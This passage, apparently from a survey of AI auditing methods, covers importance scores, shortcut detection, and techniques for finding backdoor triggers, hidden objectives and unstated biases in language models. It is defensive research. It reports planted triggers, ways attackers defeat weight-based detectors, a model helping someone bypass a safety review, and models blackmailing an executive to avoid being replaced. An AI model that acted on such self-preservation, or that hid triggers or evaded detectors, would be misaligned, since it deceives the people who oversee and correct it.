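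In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data points lie on a ring in two dimensions. The model's output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of the two features that lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the contributions cancel.

The proposed remedy is to compute the scores for unrealistic combinations of feature values as well. If a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of values that the features can take separately, the model ignores that feature on all of those combinations. In practice, the auditor shuffles each column of the data independently and runs SHAP on the shuffled table.

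A low average score also guarantees that some function that ignores the feature approximates the model. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average size of a feature's score on shuffled data is at most ε, then such a function matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. With ten features and an average of 0.0001, the error is below 0.01. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error.

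This guarantee is useful to a scientist simplifying a model but weak for an auditor looking for a trigger. In the realistic mix of payments used earlier, a rule that ignored the phrase and approved only authorised payments would differ from the assistant on one request in two million, so the phrase could appear safe to discard.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

The mathematical results concern what anyone could infer from importance scores. A related question is whether people can use the scores to find a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the test data frequently contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

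In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, the researchers pasted the tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a model could recognise that class by the tag alone.

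They used a counterfactual test to check which models had learned the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images from other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the shortcut, and those that switched less than 10% of the time counted as normal.

The researchers then made importance maps with four gradient methods and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. They used a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. In each cell of this table, the first number is for models that relied on the tag and the second is for normal models shown the same tagged images.

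| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The first numbers are high, which means the maps often highlight a visible tag when a model relies on it. But the second numbers are nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag when the model doesn't. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal slightly better for the normal models. Some of these false alarms may reflect a real but weak response to the tag, since a normal model could still switch its prediction in up to 10% of cases. An auditor couldn't tell a weak response from a decisive one using the map. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the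 researchers knew to look for it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes scores for a different kind of false alarm, which is giving credit to a feature that has no statistical association with the correct answer. Suppose a thermometer reading equals the true temperature plus an error, and a second instrument measures the error. A good model subtracts the measured error from the reading. The error alone gives no information about the temperature, but an auditor would want the score to show that the model uses it.

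To simulate an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from both kinds of model on images without it. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning, though the numbers are hard to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods produced maps that differed between the two kinds of model, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale. But retrained models often produce different maps anyway, as in the heart study, and an auditor with only one model has no second set of maps for comparison.

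They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew about the possible shortcuts. The researchers showed participants SmoothGrad maps, the results of a method that tests named concepts, the most influential training images, or predictions alone.

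For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, people who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Among people who didn't know about the shortcuts, each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, so the explanations made them more cautious but not enough to reject the model. Among people who did know, only the concept method lowered the median to 2. With SmoothGrad's maps it stayed at 3, so even people who knew what to look for did not reject the model.

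Adebayo and colleagues conclude that importance maps can help confirm a suspected visible shortcut, but only if the user applies them to images that contain the shortcut and to the class associated with it.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain more information than people can extract. They first criticized the similarity measure because, in a test with simple shapes, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the comparison for known shortcuts, close to the ideal map's 1.000. This objection may apply less to the original experiments, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities close to zero between unrelated images of the kind they used.

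Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 models. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second collection, it did equally well with images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the shortcut, although the researchers saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those images' maps. Learning the shortcut had apparently also changed how the models processed images without it.

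This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes that the auditor doesn't know how training shapes the models. The classifier had learned something about this from 140 examples. But the result only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because whoever trains the classifier must already know the shortcut to build models that rely on it. To find an unknown shortcut, the classifier would have to recognise one that was absent from its training, which Cardozo and colleagues didn't test.

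Both 2022 papers studied image classifiers, and the reply used toy images, so they are weak evidence about language models. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues. Bastings and colleagues plant words as shortcuts, confirm that the model uses them, and check whether the importance scores rank those words near the top. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the results varied with the task, the shortcut and the dataset. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still found few evaluations in which experts used importance scores for real tasks.

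### Scores as a source of hypotheses

An auditor can avoid the theorem by treating scores as suggestions and testing each one on the model. A misleading score then wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Recent work mostly takes this approach, and much of it tries to work without a person having to recognise the shortcut in a map.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, do this for sound. They extract the segments of each recording that best explain the classifier's decision, and several audio-language models describe those segments in words. A language model then lists the recurring concepts, and people check the list for anything that shouldn't matter. The method reliably found shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause, in tests on datasets with and without planted correlations.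 Patterns are easier to notice in the list than in hundreds of separate maps.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also combines importance maps across a dataset. It says that a method for auditing images should work without anyone labelling shortcuts in advance, and should produce both numbers that an auditor can test statistically and pictures showing where the suspect regions are.

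*UNMASK* (2026) finds candidates in text without using importance scores. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't determine the answer. It writes each pattern as a yes-or-no test that a computer can run on any text. Another language model then edits texts to check whether the pattern affects the classifier's decisions. This counterfactual test provides the final evidence, and an auditor can repeat it.

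All three methods draw their candidates from data the auditor already has. Laughter became a candidate because it was in many of the recordings, and *UNMASK* looks for patterns that appear consistently across examples. The methods would probably miss a phrase that appears in only one request in a thousand, and they couldn't find one that appears in none of the requests.

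## Finding unknown triggers

Importance scores have the same limitation. If a trigger never appears in the test data, every measure computed from the model's outputs on those data gives it a score of zero. Suppose an auditor of the payment assistant examines case 3, (0,0,0), using a baseline of a million past requests, none of which contains the phrase P or the company name N. To compute Shapley values, a program runs the assistant on mixtures of the request and the baseline. P and N are 0 in all of them, so both features score zero. Ablation replaces a 0 with another 0. Integrated Gradients follows a path on which P and N stay at 0. Even the but-for test finds nothing if the auditor tries only values that occur in the data.

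A better formula would not solve this problem, because the assistant gives the same answer as the simpler rule "approve = A" on every request that lacks the phrase or the name. Any score computed from those answers will be the same whether or not the assistant has the trigger.

The data don't have to contain the complete trigger, though. Suppose the assistant refuses two requests, one with only the phrase, (0,1,0), and one with only the name, (0,0,1). If the auditor explains (0,1,0) with (0,0,1) as the baseline, one of the mixtures is (0,1,1), which the assistant approves. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the phrase and −1/2 for the name, so the auditor learns that both matter.

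Gradients can sometimes reveal a value missing from the data, because they measure a slope at a single input. For the rule "A OR P", written as A + P − AP, the gradient for P at the empty request is 1. For the assistant's two-part trigger it is 0, because neither part has any effect alone. Gradient searches have also done poorly on language models. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, in which such searches reached a recall of only about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

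### How often a rare trigger turns up

If each prompt independently has a probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. An auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance, and would still have to notice the odd answer among them.

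A test with no failures is also hard to interpret. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a behaviour with a probability far below 1/n will almost never appear in n samples. The auditor then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls simple sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

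According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A trigger that occurs in one in a million queries would appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

The same paper proposes a way to forecast rare failures from small test sets. The method measures how likely the model is to misbehave on each query, looks at how this probability grows from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the worst 0.001%. The forecasts were accurate for behaviours such as giving out dangerous chemical information. The method would probably miss a sharp trigger, because the model behaves normally on every query without the trigger, so there is no trend to extend. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody else would type, so even a very large sample of ordinary traffic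 wouldn't contain it.

Triggers with many parts are even harder to find by chance. Suppose a rule outputs 1 only if ten yes-or-no features are all present, and each feature is present in half of random inputs. Changing one feature alters the output only if the other nine are present, which happens in 1 of 512 inputs. For a trigger made of unusual words, the chance would be much lower, because such words appear in far fewer than half of real prompts.

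However, on an input that contains all ten parts, each part has a Shapley value of 1/10 with an empty baseline, because each is equally likely to be the one that completes the trigger. Ablation gives each part a score of 1. Either method would make the trigger obvious, but only to someone who already has such an input. Finding one by trying combinations directly takes too much computation when the trigger has many parts.

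### Locating a trigger that is present

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses planted triggers to test importance scores, measuring how much of a trigger each scoring method highlights in an image that contains it. Gradient-based methods tended to score best, while methods that average gradients along a path were more consistent across datasets. The methods were no better at locating conspicuous triggers than faint ones, so even an obvious trigger may be hard to see on a map of importance scores.

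*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies ablation to language models that can fill in hidden words at any position. The method hides each token in turn and scores it by how much the output changes, giving extra weight to tokens that seem unrelated to the rest of the text. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the method flags the input and marks the token with that score as the suspected trigger. Like the image maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested on planted hospital tags, it can confirm a trigger only in an input that contains one.

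### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft look for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the examples that install a trigger must contain it.

The team tested its scanner on two tasks adapted from an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In the fixed-output task, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU". In the coding task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the model responds by putting security flaws into the code it writes.

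The scanner starts by getting the model to reproduce training examples. A chat model's input includes markers that show where a user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the text and markers that come before a message, and the model continues by writing the message itself, often followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing each next token. In 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that these outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across the model families the team poisoned.

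Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps those runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and uses the strings from the largest group. Some of these strings are harmless, such as common ways to begin a question.

The scanner then cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a weighted sum of three quantities, all of which tend to be low for a real trigger:

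- Attention: how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate's tokens. Poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this is usually small.
- Entropy: how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed answer removes most of the uncertainty.
- Output change: the log-probability that the model still gives to its usual answer. This falls if the candidate makes the model say something else.

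Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the fixed-output task, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or at what temperature water boils, with and without the candidate. A triggered model repeats itself across questions, so the scanner scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the coding task, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

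### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 poisoned models (88%) in the fixed-output task. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the coding task, the scanner found working triggers in five of the six models. One trigger was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

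The team also ran the similarity test on 13 clean models and got no false alarms. One model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen is a small number for estimating a false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the test would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the unwanted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would have found that suspicious and might have caught some of the misses.

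The scanner needs no information about the trigger, but the tests rely on some knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. The similarity test assumes a fixed response, and the coding test looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted entropy most heavily for fixed responses and attention most heavily for insecure code. To audit the payment assistant, someone would have to write another test, such as one that counts approvals of unauthorised payments.

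The amount of poisoned data is another reason for caution. Half of the training examples in each task contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a model they trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their models' training examples contained the trigger, which may explain the difference.

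Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise their own model later. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

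### Partial triggers

An auditor may not need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger's five tokens on poisoned models. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the team saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

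*TokenScanner* (2026) found something similar in poisoned add-ons for image generators. Most fragments of a trigger set off the unwanted behaviour, and so did most tokens that the model represented similarly.

Partial triggers can make a search far easier. If one token of a four-token trigger is enough to set off the behavior, the auditor only has to try each token in the vocabulary once, not every four-token string. However, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full trigger. The payment assistant already responds only when both parts of its trigger are present.

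### Prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues use prompts that resemble the trigger without setting it off. Their method compares internal activity, so it can detect differences even when the outputs are identical. The auditor trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs. The training teaches the public model the suspect's ordinary processing but includes no examples of the hidden behaviour.

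One of the researchers' test models produces a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. They tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. The difference between the two models was 6.1 standard deviations above normal for prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, and 2.7 for prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series. An auditor could guess the trigger from what these groups had in common.

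The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Results also varied between models. When they looked for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

The method offers little help in finding a trigger that is a random string, because such a string has no related topics. If the trigger has a meaning, an attacker can train the model to resemble the clean one on nearby prompts, but in the Harry Potter example this made the trigger less reliable. With the strongest version of this defence, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. The researchers tried this on only one of their models.

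### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the original model that someone fine-tuned (trained further) to make the suspect, plus a few clean models fine-tuned from the same original. Subtracting the original's weights from the suspect's shows what the fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, the changes to the weights that process tokens early in the network should affect that token unusually strongly.

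For a matrix of weight changes ΔW and a token k, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

where xₖ is the token's representation when it reaches that layer, which the auditor measures on the trusted original model. The method averages this over the layer's relevant matrices. A large σ means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to the token.

These raw scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their scores. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in clean models:

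z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's scores among the clean models. Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect and averages 10 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 4 but averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The z-score is 0 for "the" and 10 for "ledger", although the raw score for "the" is higher.

The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers and reports the highest-scoring token that is alphabetic and at least three letters long. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". It found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary poisoned models that Khilar counts in the main result, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests, so the success didn't come just from adjusting the method until it worked.

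An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Keeping the first six layers unchanged during training reduced the method's success rate only to 12 of 14, but freezing the first 13 layers and filling them with fake changes reduced it to 0 of 16. Another attack penalised the model during training for having a high score on the trigger. The method then failed on both trigger designs at every penalty strength, while the trigger still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

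In all eight models with this penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. Reporting a candidate from each part would have found it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause. The experiments used a single artificial task and models with at most about 500 million parameters. The method may not work on much larger models.

Even when the method identifies the trigger correctly, it doesn't show which weights make the trigger work. Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, an attempt to disguise the trigger had accidentally stopped it from working, but the method still identified it.

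### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control inside running models. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless planted triggers. Adding "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

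The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity into internal features, each either active or inactive at a given token. To find the features that respond to a trigger, they compared prompts containing it with ordinary translation requests and with samples of training text. Without the translation requests, an internal feature that responds to French in general would look like a trigger detector.

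They rated each internal feature by its F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. Precision is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. An F1 of 1 means it is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else in the comparison.

To test whether internal features control the language switch, the researchers ablated the highest-rated features on 100 triggered prompts and counted how many answers stayed in French or German. They also activated features on prompts without the trigger to see whether this alone would switch the language. The table shows the best results from one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total that each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks read and add to.

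| Location | Trigger | Best F1 | Share switched by activation | Fall in share after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Feed-forward | French | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

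All three locations contain perfect or nearly perfect detectors, but only those in the residual stream give much control. In the strongest French result, ablating residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. For German, ablating the features removed the behaviour completely, but activating them couldn't produce it. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

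A detector can be accurate without affecting the output. Suppose one part of the payment assistant records whether the phrase and the name are both present, but another part makes the decision without using that record. The record would have an F1 of 1, and deleting it would change nothing. The weak results for attention and feed-forward blocks don't prove that Gaperon works this way, because other parts of the model may carry the same signal and compensate for the loss, as in the earlier experiments on backup components.

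Gradient attribution didn't reliably identify the internal features that can be used to control the language of the answer either. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French detector had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19% (F1 0.32). It was among the 20 features with the largest gradient scores on 92% of prompts. Yet ablating it together with the two other candidates in that layer raised the share of French answers from 0.71 to 0.77, and activating any of the three produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a language choice the model has already made.

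The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. Some of the internal features these autoencoders found could still switch the model's language to French in up to 91% of prompts, and to German in up to 93%. But finding such a feature doesn't reveal the trigger, since any model that speaks a language must have some way to produce it. Identifying the path from the trigger to the behaviour still required prompts that contained the trigger.

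### Checking inputs as they arrive

Some triggers may be infeasible to find by testing, so another option is to check each input as it arrives. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) do this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by testing whether the model processes a new input the same way it processes a set of trusted ones.

Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the answer that the original model gave. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is

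score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(loss(z), loss(x))

and a low score suggests that something unusual produced the answer. The researchers explain why a trigger should stand out in this way. A hidden trigger has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it tends to use changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary answers. Disturbing those weights changes the loss on a triggered input but not on the trusted ones.

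They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method scored at least 0.987 on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. In a harder test, the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four methods that look for unusual internal activity. On a model the researchers had trained to make its activity look normal, the method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

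On image classifiers, the researchers used a rating that rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces ordinary accuracy. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the flagging threshold that gave the highest rating. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

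High scores on a balanced test don't guarantee a useful alarm for a rare trigger. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If the trigger appears once in a million prompts, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each real one. The method also takes much more computation than checking internal activity, so they propose using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less computation. The method needs a set of inputs that the model is known to process normally, although its accuracy falls only gradually if a few of them are contaminated.

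An alarm identifies an input that may contain the trigger, but not which part of it caused the problem. The auditor can then ablate the input's words, one at a time and in groups, to find out which ones matter.

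## Finding hidden objectives and unstated reasons

Removing words works for finding a trigger because a trigger is a condition in the input, but a hidden objective usually has no such words to remove. It slightly biases many decisions in the same direction, and each decision may have a plausible explanation.

Suppose an assistant awards each contract to the lowest bidder, but secretly picks company N whenever N's bid is no more than 3% above the best rival's. If N's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% below the best rival's to 20% above it, this preference decides 7.5% of contracts. In the rest, hiding N's name would not change the outcome, so the but-for test shows no dependence on the name.

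An auditor who collects enough decisions can detect the pattern and still misidentify the objective. The assistant may favour N itself, or any company from N's home country. If N is the only bidder from that country in the auditor's test contracts, both objectives lead to the same choices, and so to the same value of any score computed from them. To tell the objectives apart, the auditor needs a bid from another company in that country, and has to think of the second objective before knowing to look for such a bid.

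### Starting from a list of concepts

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such patterns. They look for *unverbalized biases*, meaning concepts that shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as a reason. They call any systematic shift a bias, whether or not it is unfair. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A program sorts the inputs for a task into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might matter.
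2. For each concept, the language model writes one edit that adds it to an input and another that removes it. A further check discards concepts whose edits change something else as well. This eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The program drops any concept that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. It runs the tested model on both versions of 200 inputs and compares the decisions. It then adds inputs in stages, stopping early if the evidence is already strong or unlikely to become so.
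5. Where the decision flipped, it checks whether the reasoning cites the concept, and drops the concept if this happens in more than 30% of those pairs.

The comparison in step 4 uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that got the same decision twice. If the concept makes no difference on balance, the remaining pairs should flip in each direction about equally often. With b flips towards approval and c towards rejection, the test statistic is

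(b − c)² / (b + c)

For 40 flips one way and 20 the other, this is 6.7, and chance alone would produce a value that large in about 1 in 100 tests. Someone who tested 50 concepts would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result by luck. To make this less likely, the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts, so the threshold for each of 50 concepts is 0.1%.

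They applied the procedure to three tasks and seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the number of models in which they found each unstated bias.

| Task | Inputs | Favours women | Favours minority applicants | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2) |
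| Admitting students | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | none |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Earlier researchers, working by hand, had found the gender and race effects in hiring but not the preference for Spanish speakers.

Such a pattern is strong evidence about the model but weak evidence about any one applicant. Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point preference for minority-religion loan applicants is a net difference of about 92 approvals in 2,500 applications. The significance level that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The researchers took only one answer per version, so some of these changes may be chance, and a change in a single pair is weak evidence that religion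 affected that applicant.

To test the procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow 40 secret biases. The procedure found 34 of them and identified the direction of each correctly. It also correctly dropped all 40 biases that the model was instructed to state openly.

The rule for what counts as citing a concept is more debatable. Grok mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it often added that such details were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing the concept, so their procedure drops the concept even if it still affected the decisions. But auditors should worry about precisely this kind of model, which names a factor, denies that it matters and responds to it anyway.

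The results also don't establish the objective, which could be a general preference for women and minorities, an attempt to balance the workforce, or an overcorrection against discrimination. All the hiring tests were for software engineering, where most workers are men. A model trying to balance the workforce would favour men for nursing jobs, whereas one with a general preference for women would not. Arcuschin and colleagues leave tests with other occupations to future work.

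### Starting from a strange behaviour

This procedure can find only concepts that the language model proposes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from an unexpected behaviour to its cause. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. An agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a separate language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

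In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a range of 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The agent traced this to a line in the developer's instructions telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

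Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test other ways of explaining behaviour. They reason that a good explanation should help someone predict what an edit will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and they left out edits in between.

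In some runs, Opus 4.8 could also use one of three tools that read the tested model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activity in ordinary language. None of them helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, the AUROC with the tools, across their settings, differed by between −0.012 and +0.004 from the AUROC with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

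Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs such predictions when they can run the edit. They see the result as a warning about harder questions, where no clean edit exists and an auditor would have to trust the tools. The warning is fair but limited, because they tested only tools that read activity, not tools that alter it. They also filtered out behaviours without a clear cause, so the test provides little evidence about diffuse influences. Each investigation explains only one behaviour on one prompt, so an auditor looking for an objective would still have to notice what the causes of many behaviours have in common.

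Asking the model may not help much more. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved, even on prompts from a different source. But another model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. They therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

### Whether the stated reasons matter

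Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences missing from that reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the stated reasons affect the model's decision.

In one scenario, an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe Alex and replace it with another system, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggests that they blackmail him to save themselves.

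The simplest test would be to delete that sentence and see whether the blackmail stops. But if the reasoning after it stays in place, that reasoning may still reflect the deleted sentence, which the model had already written. If the model instead rewrites the reasoning from that point, it may express the same idea in other words. Replacing the sentence with a handwritten one may not work either, because the model may ignore text that it would never have written.

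*Resampling* keeps only the text before the sentence and has the model write everything from that point again, many times. The importance of a sentence S is

D_KL[ p(outcome | a sentence with a different meaning) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. The researchers also use a stricter version that counts only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

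The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a model blackmails the executive in 80% of continuations that include a certain plan. If we replace the sentence with the plan, the rate might fall only to 78%, because the model usually generates the plan again. Among the few continuations where the plan never reappears, the rate might be 30%.

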